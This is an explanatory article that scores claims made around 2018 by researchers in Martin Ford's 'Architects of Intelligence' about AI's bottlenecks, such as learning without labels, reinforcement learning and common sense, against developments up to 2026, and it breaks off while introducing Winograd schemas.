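# How leading researchers' claims of about 2018 on AI's bottlenecks have held up

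## What researchers said was missing in 2018, and how such claims can be scored

In artificial intelligence (AI), a bottleneck is a missing ability or method that someone claims will hold back progress until it is supplied. Around 2018, many of the field's best-known researchers publicly named bottlenecks. Some said that machines could not learn without labelled data, had no common sense, or could not tell causes from correlations. Others said that machines lacked abstraction, or a child's ability to learn quickly from a few examples and from handling things. Within a few years, neural networks trained to predict text had changed the evidence on all these points.

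The main record of the claims is Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with 23 researchers and entrepreneurs. Enough time has passed to check what they said. How well their claims held up also matters for forecasts of whether advanced AI will do what its developers intend, because those forecasts rely on the same kind of expert judgement.

### AI in 2018

Most of the AI progress that excited people in 2018 came from deep learning. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. A deep network arranges the units in many layers. During training, the program compares the network's output with the correct output. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, a method called backpropagation, and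 adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation dates from the 1980s, but it did not work very well until computers were fast enough and datasets large enough.

After that the results came quickly. In 2012 two students of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, won a big image-recognition contest with almost half the error rate of the best rival systems. In 2016 Google Translate moved to neural networks, and AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, told Ford that nobody had really expected these things. He remembered being amazed in 2014 by a network that wrote captions for photographs. He would have said no if someone had asked him a year earlier whether that was a year away. The captions could also be badly wrong. Gary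 Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, cited a Google system that mistook a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator full of food and drinks.

Most systems in use learned by supervised learning, in which people label every training example with the right answer, such as by marking photographs "dog" or "no dog" or pairing documents with a human translation. Ford estimated that perhaps 95 per cent of practical applications worked this way. Collecting the labels was slow and expensive, and it favoured companies that already had a lot of data.

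In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and gets a reward when it succeeds, so it doesn't need to be given the answers. AlphaGo relied on this method, and its successor AlphaZero reached excellent play with no hand-labelled examples. But the method requires an enormous amount of practice. Yann LeCun, the third of the pioneers and by then at Facebook, said that a program has to play more games than all of humanity has in the last 3,000 years. That is fine for a board game on a fast computer, but a car that learned the same way would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it worked out how to avoid them.

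Unsupervised learning is the older, broader term for learning from unlabelled data. LeCun preferred "self-supervised learning", which now usually means predicting one part of the data from the rest. Hinton explained to Ford why the older terms fit this case badly. A network trained to predict the next word in a long string of text uses the ordinary supervised learning algorithm, but the next word serves as the label, so nobody has to add one.

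A network trained on this task is a language model. It takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every possible next fragment of a word). For a text of $N$ words, training lowers the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right word a probability of one quarter scores 1.39 on that word. At one half it scores 0.69, and at certainty, zero. To get the average down over millions of sentences, a network has to pick up grammar and at least something about the things the sentences describe. How much it could pick up that way was anyone's guess in 2018.

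Two language models of that year turned the idea into a general method. OpenAI released the first GPT in June, and Google released BERT in October. GPT predicted the next word, while BERT filled in words blanked out of a passage, using the text on both sides of the gap. Both began with pretraining, a long stage of prediction on a large amount of unlabelled text. A shorter second stage still used labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions about a paragraph. Ford held his interviews between February and August, so GPT came out while he was still interviewing and BERT after he had finished.

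### Who named what

Ford, a futurist who writes about automation, asked everyone about jobs, the risks of AI and the path to human-level AI. He asked what hurdles remained and, if they were willing to guess, when it would be reached. Almost all the conversations took at least an hour. The publisher, Packt, had them transcribed and edited the text, and each speaker could then revise and expand it.

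He sorted his interviewees very roughly by their attitude to deep learning. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had built it, and others, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, had developed it further. Most of the rest regarded it as one tool among several. Nine of the interviews, drawn from both groups, together cover the main bottlenecks.

| Researcher | Base in 2018 | What he said was missing | How it came up |
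|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Facebook | Learning how the world works by observing it, as babies do; he expected common sense to follow | Open question about the path to human-level AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google; University of Toronto | A general form of unsupervised learning; reasoning as good as a person's | Ford proposed unsupervised learning and Hinton agreed, with a qualification; Hinton raised reasoning himself |
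| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | A grasp of cause and effect; unsupervised learning; language tied to real things | Open question about research problems |
| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind | Abstract concepts, and carrying them over to new domains; better language understanding; symbol manipulation by newer methods | Open question about hurdles |
| Judea Pearl | University of California, Los Angeles | Causal models, for reasoning about actions and about what would have happened otherwise | Ford put the claim to him, citing Pearl's own book, and he agreed |
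| Gary Marcus | Formerly head of Uber's AI labs | Abstract inference; real comprehension of language; coping with unfamiliar situations; common sense | Open question about hurdles |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | A toddler's common-sense grasp of objects and of other people's actions; learning from one or a few examples | Open questions about hurdles and about his methods |
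| Oren Etzioni | Allen Institute for AI | Common sense; background knowledge; reasoning | Ford opened with Etzioni's common-sense project |
| Rodney Brooks | Rethink Robotics | Dexterity; memory of experience from day to day; long-term goals | Open question about hurdles, after talk of robot hands |

On publication day, Ford told Axios, for *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, that the field seemed unsettled, unlike physics. Few of the people he spoke to thought deep learning would reach human-like intelligence by itself. They came closest to agreeing on unsupervised learning, which many wanted to explore next. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, argued that a computer needed thousands of labelled pictures to learn what a coffee mug is, while no parent has ever pointed out thousands of mugs to a child.

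The mix of answers depends heavily on whom Ford interviewed. If he had invited nine roboticists, dexterity would presumably have been the most common answer. He chose famous people and admitted that the choice was subjective. Seven of the 23 had worked for Google or its parent company, and 19 worked in the United States. AI researchers also tend to become famous for a particular line of work, and most of the nine named something close to their own. Pearl had spent 30 years on causation, Etzioni's institute was putting $125 million into common sense, LeCun's group was trying to get machines to learn by observation, and Brooks built robots. This need not be bias, since a person who believes that causation is the main obstacle has good reason to spend a career on it.

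Ford's questions sometimes supplied the answer as well. In the plainest case, he asked Hinton whether a general form of unsupervised learning was one of the primary obstacles. Hinton said yes, then pointed out that predicting what happens next is one form of it and that supervised algorithms can already do that. Listing him only among those who thought unsupervised learning was missing would leave out the more interesting half of his reply. The prompting matters less for Pearl and Etzioni, because Pearl had already put his view on record in a book and Etzioni had done so through a research programme.

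Ford also steered some interviewees more gently, by contrasting machine learning with the way a child learns when he talked to LeCun, Hinton and Hassabis. This may make the agreement on unsupervised learning look a little stronger in print than it was. But the agreement was probably real, since Bengio brought the subject up before Ford did and Ng named it in answer to an open question.

Two of the nine, Pearl and Marcus, also set out their views without an interviewer, which provides an independent check. *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*, a March 2018 post on the blog Thinking Complete, summarised a recent paper by each. Pearl's paper makes the same argument about causes that he made to Ford. Marcus's lists ten limitations of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to slightly altered tasks and inability to separate causation from correlation.

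Because the speakers could revise their interviews, the book fairly represents what they were willing to stand behind but is a poor guide to what they would have said off guard. *Book review Architects of Intelligence by Martin Ford 2018*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that human-level AI and its dangers are sensitive subjects for people whose careers involve making progress in AI. That probably affected their comments on risk more than those on common sense or causation. Still, someone who runs a laboratory has reasons to describe the missing piece as hard but within reach.

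### The four parts of a bottleneck claim

"AI will get nowhere without common sense" is several claims in one, and they can fare differently.

- The **absence claim** is that current systems lack the ability.
- The **need claim** is that AI cannot progress far, or cannot reach human level, without it.
- The **route claim** is about how researchers will obtain the ability, or about which methods cannot supply it.
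- The **timing claim** is about how long that will take.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that in 2018 a specialist in human memory had said that translation programs lose track of who is speaking in a novel, and that no publisher would print a machine-translated novel until they stopped doing so. The specialist had added that the cure was a memory module copied from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and that it would take twenty years to build.

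Now suppose events went like this. Tests from 2018 confirm that the programs of the day mixed up the speakers after a chapter or so. In 2021 publishers start to print machine translations of short novels with small casts, despite occasional mix-ups, but translations of long novels are still unusable. In 2024 a company releases a program that keeps track of the speakers through all of *War and Peace*, but keeps its design secret.

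The specialist was right about what was missing. She was right that it was needed for long novels but wrong that it was needed for short ones. Her timing was off by fourteen years. People outside the company can't judge whether she was right about the route, because they don't know whether the program contains anything like a hippocampus. People who remember only that she said machines couldn't follow a novel will call her right or wrong depending on which part of her claim they have in mind.

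Claims that current systems lack some ability are the easiest to get right, because anyone who works with a system every day knows what it fails at, so these claims earn the least credit. They also describe only the systems of their time. If a claim was true of the programs of 2018, a program that gains the missing ability in 2023 does not make it false.

How soon a need claim can be tested depends on what the ability is said to be needed for. LeCun told Ford that there would be no significant progress until machines could learn by observation. Large advances by some other route could have contradicted him fairly soon. Pearl had no doubt that causal reasoning was essential to human-level AI, and nobody can test that until such an AI exists and people agree that it does. A need claim is also weaker than a claim that the ability would be enough. Pearl was not sure that causal reasoning would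 be enough. LeCun called his own hurdle the first mountain, with an unknown number behind it, and Bengio used much the same image. If machines acquired the ability and still fell short of people, that would not count against any of the three.

Most of the disagreement in 2018 was about how to overcome AI's limitations. LeCun and Marcus both held that machines had no common sense. LeCun thought it would emerge once machines learned by observation. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on abstract variables, as in an ordinary computer program. A tally of experts who said AI lacked common sense would count the two together and hide this dispute, which the next few years would test.

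Researchers often gave no timing or a very wide range. Bengio refused to guess a date for human-level AI, so there is no date to score. LeCun thought the breakthrough in learning by observation might come in two years and then need another ten to work properly, or might take ten or twenty, and he said he had no idea which. A range that wide is hard to get wrong, so getting it right is weak evidence of foresight.

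Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if the evidence up to late 2026 agrees with it, as the speaker meant it. It is *partly borne out* if it holds for some of the tasks or systems it covered and fails for others, as with the long and short novels. It is *not borne out* if the evidence contradicts it. It is *undecided* if the time to test it has not come, if the evidence is out of reach, or if it is too vague for any evidence to settle, in which case it gets no credit for not having been contradicted.

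### Behaviour and mechanism

A claim that a machine lacks an ability can mean that it fails at the relevant tasks or that it succeeds at them in the wrong way. The same system often lacks the ability under one reading and has it under the other.

DeepMind trained a network to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The network seemed to have discovered the trick of breaking through the wall and trapping the ball above it, where it ricochets across many bricks. Marcus told Ford that moving the paddle up by three pixels was enough to break the whole system. He thought the network had memorised many contingencies and had no concept of a wall, though someone looking only at its score would say it had mastered the game.

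Marcus draws a conclusion about mechanism from behaviour observed after a small change to the conditions. His complaint is useful because anybody can make the same change to a later system and see what happens. Brooks complained that AlphaGo doesn't know what a game is, or that humans exist. He was surely right, but no sequence of Go moves could have shown him to be wrong, so a claim of this kind can't be scored without some other test.

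Bengio was more relaxed about this. When Ford suggested that a network that recognises an object still doesn't understand it, he answered that understanding comes in degrees, and that a cat understands a door, though not as well as a person does. On that view, the useful question is how far a system's competence extends.

So a claim about what machines cannot do should be judged by their behaviour, including under altered conditions. Judging a claim about how they work requires evidence from inside the network, or errors that reveal the method. Where a speaker plainly meant both, the two readings need separate scores because a single verdict would mislead.

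### Tests that change after a machine passes them

In 2011 IBM's program Watson won at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Marcus had thought that understanding natural language was too hard for the AI of the day, and he was surprised enough to return to the subject. He later worked out that about 95 per cent of the answers on the show were titles of Wikipedia pages. Watson had mostly been retrieving items from a restricted set, so the problem was narrower than it looked.

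This might be a correction or an excuse. Here it seems to be a correction, because others can check the 95 per cent figure for the quiz and Marcus was open about having forecast wrongly. But a critic who decides after every success that the task never required the ability in question is making a claim that nothing can refute. Defenders of AI can do the reverse, and narrow "common sense" until it means whatever the latest model gets right.

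By 2018 the Turing test had already become this kind of loose standard. In Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. LeCun said that a machine would pass at some point, but that the test was too easy to trick and had to some extent "already been and gone". Ford kept using the test but made it harder, asking Hinton about a conversation of two hours instead of five minutes, and Tenenbaum about one with no time limit. The same book therefore treats the test both as something machines had more or less passed and as something that might be decades off. It counts in LeCun's favour that he discounted the test before language models could hold a long conversation, because the same remark made afterwards would deserve more suspicion.

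To address the problem, Etzioni's institute planned to define a benchmark for common sense before building systems that might pass it. Cyc, an older project, had spent 35 years assembling common-sense knowledge for machines to reason with, but he thought it had never been able to measure its progress empirically. He gave Ford examples of questions that machines struggled with. Would an elephant fit through a doorway? If someone moves a plant from a dark part of the room to nearer the window, will its leaves grow faster, slower or at the same rate?

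Questions like these are valuable now because they are dated and because the person who made the claim chose them. But once published, they can end up in the training text of later models, which may then reproduce answers they could not have worked out. New questions of the same kind avoid this problem. A harder test devised after a machine has passed the old one may be reasonable, but it tests a new claim with a later date, so it can't be used to defend the 2018 claim.

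## Learning without labelled data

Ford's interviewees came closest to agreeing about learning without labels, and Yann LeCun made the boldest claim about it. He told Ford that machines could not learn how the world works by watching it, as babies and animals do in their first months. A baby learns that the world has three dimensions, that an object hidden behind another is still there, and that things fall. It learns a huge amount this way before anyone can tell it "this is a cat". LeCun called this inability "the main hurdle", and expected no significant progress until researchers overcame it.

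He had video in mind as the material, and asked how long it would take before machines could learn how the world works by watching YouTube. Common sense was supposed to emerge as a by-product. He gave several answers, and ended by saying it would probably take ten years to find the breakthrough and for it to have some consequence in the real world, which would be about 2028.

### The cake

LeCun had already made the argument in a 2016 talk at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the joke and the annoyance it caused.

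In his slides *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) ranked the three kinds of learning by how many bits of information the machine has to predict for each sample. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely.

| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | Sponge | Any part of its input from any other part, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |
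| Supervised | Icing | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Reinforcement | Cherry | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some samples only |

Training data must contain enough information to determine a large network's many weights. The slides quote Hinton making the same point about people. He argues that the brain has about $10^{14}$ connections and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, so the brain needs about $10^5$ constraints a second, and only the senses supply that many.

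The slides of a 2018 tutorial, *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, compare the amount of information in the labels and images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, each assigned to one of 1,000 categories. A label carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, so all the labels together hold about 12.8 million bits. The images hold about 500 billion bits, even at 128 by 128 pixels.

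The argument's weak point is that some bits are worth much more than others. Many of those 500 billion describe details such as the exact shade of a lawn, and LeCun himself warns in his slides that the bits are unreliable. A reward contains very little information, but all of it is about whether the system succeeded.

Researchers in reinforcement learning responded with their own version of the cake. DeepMind's had many cherries, which represented rewards, because a system that receives many rewards gets more information. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the same picture in 2017. He paired it with Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that treats whatever the program did as if that had been the goal, so failed attempts are also useful for training.

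### How a network learns from the next word

Hinton told Ford that the next word serves as its own label. He was making a point about terminology, but he described the kind of self-supervised learning that would succeed first. He treated text, video and a child wandering around a room alike. In each case the learner predicts what happens next and then finds out whether the prediction was right.

With text, a program first splits the writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000. The network takes in the tokens so far and computes a score $s_i$ for every token on the list. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

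$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The loss at that position is $-\log p$ for the token that came next. Backpropagation uses the derivative of this loss with respect to each score, which is $p_i - 1$ for the token that came next and $p_i$ for every other token.

In an invented example, the list has only four words. The text so far is "The cup rolled off the table and hit the", and the next word is "floor".

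| Word | Score | Probability | Change to score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | 2.0 | 0.644 | +0.356 | 0.755 |
| wall | 1.0 | 0.237 | −0.237 | 0.154 |
| dog | 0.0 | 0.087 | −0.087 | 0.066 |
| of | −1.0 | 0.032 | −0.032 | 0.026 |

The loss starts at $-\ln 0.644 = 0.44$ and falls to 0.28 after the correction. If the text had continued with "dog", the loss would have been 2.44 and the correction much larger. (Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, and in far smaller steps.) The program then moves to the next token and repeats, so a book of 100,000 words supplies about 100,000 labels without anyone labelling the text by hand.

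This scheme is harder to apply to video. A network can give a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, but no network can do so for every possible next frame, because even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers with 256 possible values each. A network can instead be trained to produce a single frame, with a penalty for its distance from the real one. But if a ball is equally likely to roll to −1 on the left or +1 on the right, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 0, in the middle, where the ball never goes. In video, this averaging produces a blur. A language model can avoid it by giving "left" and "right" a probability of one half each.

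In his slides, LeCun described the blur and proposed to fix it with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. He mentioned "prediction under uncertainty" to Ford as a technical subproblem that he couldn't go into. That subproblem was probably a large part of why video fell behind text. In February 2019, according to Synced, he was still saying that self-supervised learning did not work very well on video.

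### Text before video

OpenAI pretrained the first GPT, a network with 117 million weights, on about 7,000 unpublished books. After further training on labelled examples, it beat the best earlier results on nine of the twelve tasks that OpenAI tried, often against systems designed for a single task. Google pretrained BERT on books and Wikipedia, hiding about 15 per cent of the tokens for the network to predict, and BERT then set records on eleven language tasks. Both systems still needed labelled examples, but a few thousand could now produce good results because the network had already learned much about language.

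GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, made the second stage optional. It had 175 billion weights, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT, and was still trained to predict the next word. A user could put a few worked examples into the prompt and the model would continue the pattern, with no change to its weights. Given examples of addition, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, three-digit numbers correctly about 80 per cent of the time and four-digit numbers about a quarter of the time. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. So learning to predict text had produced skills that nobody had specifically trained, though very unevenly. In November 2022, ChatGPT brought a later model of this kind to the public.

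LeCun was right about what was missing when he spoke to Ford in 2018, although for text his claim was already becoming outdated. Nobody had shown how to give a machine broad background knowledge by letting it observe. Google's Word2vec had learned useful representations of single words from raw text since 2013, but that was far short of broad background knowledge.

The claim that progress required learning without labelled data has also held up well. General-purpose AI systems have begun with self-supervised pretraining, and no one has built a comparable system from human labels or rewards alone. Taken literally, "no significant progress" was too strong. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with great accuracy after training mainly on experimentally determined structures, which is supervised learning, although it also had a side task, much like BERT's, of filling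 in hidden parts of its input. But Ford's question was about the path to human-level AI, and the claim is borne out for broad ability, as opposed to one hard scientific problem.

LeCun's claim about how machines would acquire background knowledge has held up only partly, because the knowledge came from text. He was right about the general method, and by 2019 he was describing it in terms that fit GPT-3 very well. Synced quotes him as saying that the future was self-supervised learning "with massive amounts of data and very large networks".

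His ten-year estimate was far too long for text. GPT-3 came out two years after the interview and ChatGPT a little over four years after it, whereas even the fastest scenario he mentioned to Ford would have taken twelve years. The estimate is still undecided for video, since the ten years have not passed.

Hinton's remark needs less correction. Language models learn exactly as he described. He deserves credit for seeing that no new kind of learning algorithm was needed, though he did not say how far the method would go.

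### The return of reinforcement learning

For several years, the cake analogy was also a reasonably accurate description of how companies trained language models. Pretraining used most of the computation. A little supervised learning followed, and then a little reinforcement learning, with rewards based on which answers people preferred.

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's results, which showed that accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the amount of computation the model used to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for such a model, R1, in January 2025.

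The simplest version, R1-Zero, starts from a pretrained network and skips supervised examples altogether. The network gets a problem with a known answer and produces a group of attempts, each with its reasoning written out. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, which is mainly 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

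$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for the others. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, each right one has an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to mark the reasoning. Trained this way, R1-Zero improved from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent on the mathematics competition. For the finished R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised training on worked examples with reinforcement learning.

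If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the network learns nothing from them. A pretrained network that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular two-token answer about once in 2.5 billion attempts. Go is different because one player wins even when both play at random. This helps to explain why AlphaZero could start from random weights, while R1-Zero needed a pretrained network.

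*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers varied how they divided a given amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining worked best, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for weaker pretraining. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent in a model with 20 million weights.

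Companies have since gone much further. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computation in the first quarter of 2024 to 7 per cent in the last quarter of 2026. Over the same period, post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining, rose from 5 to 55 per cent. Lambert attributes this rise mostly to reinforcement learning. These are shares of all the companies' computation, including answers to users, and the figures for the later quarters are estimates. Of the computation used for pretraining and post-training alone, post-training's share rose from about 7 to about 89 per cent.

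Reinforcement learning's share of the computation can be much smaller within a single project. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts it at about 1.4 million processor-hours, or 17 per cent of the computation in one full pipeline, not counting data the researchers generated beforehand. They expect the proportion to grow as models write longer chains of reasoning and use more tools.

Dan Roberts of OpenAI expected the cherry to grow larger than the cake, according to a summary of his talk in BestHub's *Can Scaling Reinforcement Learning Turn AI Models into Real Thinkers*. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is anywhere near right, this has already happened.

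### What the larger cherry shows

High spending on reinforcement learning does not refute LeCun, though. He complained that the method yields very little information for the effort, and an inefficient method takes a great deal of computation when people use it heavily.

The philosopher Toby Ord has updated the calculation for language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Picking out one token from a list of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is an upper limit on what a model can learn from each token in pretraining. Once the model has learned how common the different tokens are, the limit falls to about 11 bits. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. A model can therefore learn at most one bit from the mark on a 10,000-token solution, compared with up to 110,000 bits from ordinary text of the same length, though a well-trained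 model has much less than that left to learn. Attempts have also become very long. Lambert shows Microsoft AI figures in which the median attempt at a software engineering task takes 93 minutes and 249 turns.

However, the few bits that reinforcement learning provides turned out to be valuable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

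This is close to a controlled comparison, because the similar losses suggest starting points of similar quality. But the reasoning models also use more computation on each answer, which accounts for some of the gain, although reinforcement learning is what made the extra computation so useful. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise credit the major gains of the preceding months to more reinforcement learning.

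It is less clear whether the rewards teach a model anything new or mostly make it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. A common test gives a model 16 attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. In the experiment on dividing up computation, more reinforcement learning hardly improved that score for the larger models, and sometimes made it slightly worse. This suggests that the training mostly made them more reliable, rather than able to solve new problems. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that scaling up reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of extra thinking. It adds that there is little data on the returns, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The small experiment is weak evidence about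 the largest systems, so Epoch AI may well be right.

Pretraining's results have improved faster than before, while its share of the computation has shrunk. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

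The cake comparison is right about where a model gets most of its information. For about seven years it was also a good guide to where companies would use their computation, but it no longer is.

### Hassabis's bet

Demis Hassabis told Ford that reinforcement learning seemed "sufficient once you scale it up enough", and that it would become as big as deep learning in the next few years. His main reason came from neuroscience. Neurons that release dopamine track the difference between the reward the brain expected and the one it got, and the brain strengthens its connections accordingly. He reasoned that the method must be scalable because the brain, the only example of general intelligence, learns partly in this way.

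The argument shows that reinforcement learning can be part of a general intelligence, but not that it can be the whole. When Ford then objected that children seem to learn mostly without rewards, Hassabis replied that children use supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and that AI would need all three. He tried to reconcile this with his argument by suggesting that the brain finds new information rewarding in itself, so that reward guides even aimless play. But if every prediction counts as a reward, then next-word prediction is also reinforcement learning, and no result could have counted against his claim.

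He was right that reinforcement learning would become important, but it took longer than he forecast. SemiAnalysis estimates that at the start of 2024, more than five years after the interview, post-training of every kind took only 5 per cent of the two companies' computation. By the end of 2026 it took over half. His phrase "the next few years" is vague, but it can hardly mean that long. The claim that reinforcement learning is sufficient remains undecided. The successes since 2024 don't support it, because they all started from pretrained networks.

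DeepMind's own work was a better guide than Hassabis's slogan. The original AlphaGo first learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Reasoning models are trained in much the same order, starting with human writing instead of human games.

LeCun had accepted that reinforcement learning works in games, where a system can practise many times without harm. Mathematics and programming turned out to be similar, because a wrong proof wastes only computation and a machine can often check the answer. The success of o1 and R1 is therefore little evidence for or against his example of the car and the cliffs.

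### Whether text prediction was what LeCun meant

LeCun can reply that he never meant predicting text, and the interview supports him. He told Ford that language was "sort of an epiphenomenon of intelligence", something secondary, though he said colleagues who worked on language disagreed vehemently. Orangutans, he said, have a great deal of common sense and very good models of the world without any language. He said this two years before GPT-3, so he did not invent the argument afterwards, and he has held to it since. Analytics India Magazine reports that he has suggested abandoning generative models, which include language models, and that he considers reinforcement learning unsuitable for reaching human-level AI.

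His earlier definition was broader. The 2017 slides define common sense as the ability to fill in the blanks, and their examples include missing text, hidden parts of images and future events. One of the two illustrations is a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. His description therefore included text prediction, though he expected the important results to come from video.

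If text counts as observation, he was right that self-supervised learning was the key to further progress, but his estimate of ten years was much too long. If only video and the like count, the estimate may still turn out about right, but AI has made much significant progress without clearing what he called the main hurdle. He could still say that none of it was progress towards the kind of understanding an orangutan has. That is a narrower claim than the one he made to Ford, and only tests in the physical world can settle it.

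## Common sense

LeCun said that orangutans had a great deal of common sense and machines had none. Researchers in 2018 used the term for everyday knowledge of objects, people and consequences, which nearly every adult has and applies without being told to. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for DARPA, the US military's research agency, Gunning (2018) divided this knowledge into three parts: how the physical world works, why people act as they do, and the facts that an average adult knows. People rarely state any of it because it is too obvious. Gunning's example is the sentence "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". Grammatically, it could mean that the canyon was flying, but a listener doesn't even notice that reading.

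In ordinary life, most of the premises people reason from are unstated, and common sense supplies them. Formal reasoning, by contrast, draws conclusions from stated premises. Common sense also differs from factual recall. A program can look up where Napoleon was born, but people know without looking it up that he would have got wet if he had fallen into the Seine, which no encyclopaedia mentions.

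Oren Etzioni's institute built programs to take school science tests. In an interview published by Packt Publishing, he said that representing photosynthesis for a machine was quite easy. Questions such as one about a plant were harder, because the program also had to know that there is more light by a window. On a full test, it got something like a D.

### A project or a by-product

Etzioni concluded that the lack of common sense was blocking his other projects, which was one reason for Project Mosaic, the institute's common-sense programme. The institute's founder, Paul Allen of Microsoft, doubled its budget in 2018 to expand the work, according to BigDATAwire's *DARPA Embraces ‘Common Sense’ Approach to AI* (2018).

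DARPA announced a programme of its own that October. Gunning called the absence of common sense "perhaps the most significant barrier" between the narrow AI of the day and more general AI. The programme's page, *Machine Common Sense*, describes two services that researchers might build. One would learn from experience, like a child. Gunning suggested testing it with versions of experiments on infants up to 18 months old, such as checking whether it registered surprise when an object broke the laws of physics. The other would learn by reading the web, "like a research librarian", and answer questions about everyday matters. He proposed testing that one with the Allen Institute's tests.

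Yoshua Bengio thought no special effort was needed. When Ford asked him about Mosaic, he said he was sure that common sense would "emerge as part of the learning process", not from somebody sticking little bits of knowledge into a machine's head, because people don't get it that way either. LeCun also expected it to emerge. Ford put this view to Etzioni, who replied that no data supported it, though he would be very excited if some appeared. He saw no sign of common sense in deep learning systems, which he described as statistical models made of matrices of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds.

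Etzioni and Gunning disagreed with Bengio and LeCun less than it sounds, since they too planned to use machine learning. They didn't want to write common sense down by hand, as the Cyc project had tried to do. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018) called that approach unwieldy and essentially never-ending, and Gunning thought Cyc's rigid symbols never quite matched the concepts people use. The disagreement was over whether common sense needed a project of its own or would come as a by-product of machines getting better at learning in general.

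### Winograd schemas

The best-known test of common sense is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, identical except for a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. The test-taker is given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must say what the pronoun refers to.

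The pairing is supposed to defeat statistical tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, for example, will get only one sentence of each pair right, so it will average 50 per cent, the same as guessing. This applies to any rule that ignores the changed word.

Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word is enough to reveal the answer. He ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out one about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in print. Without such pairs, it seemed that a program would need to know something about councils, demonstrators and violence.

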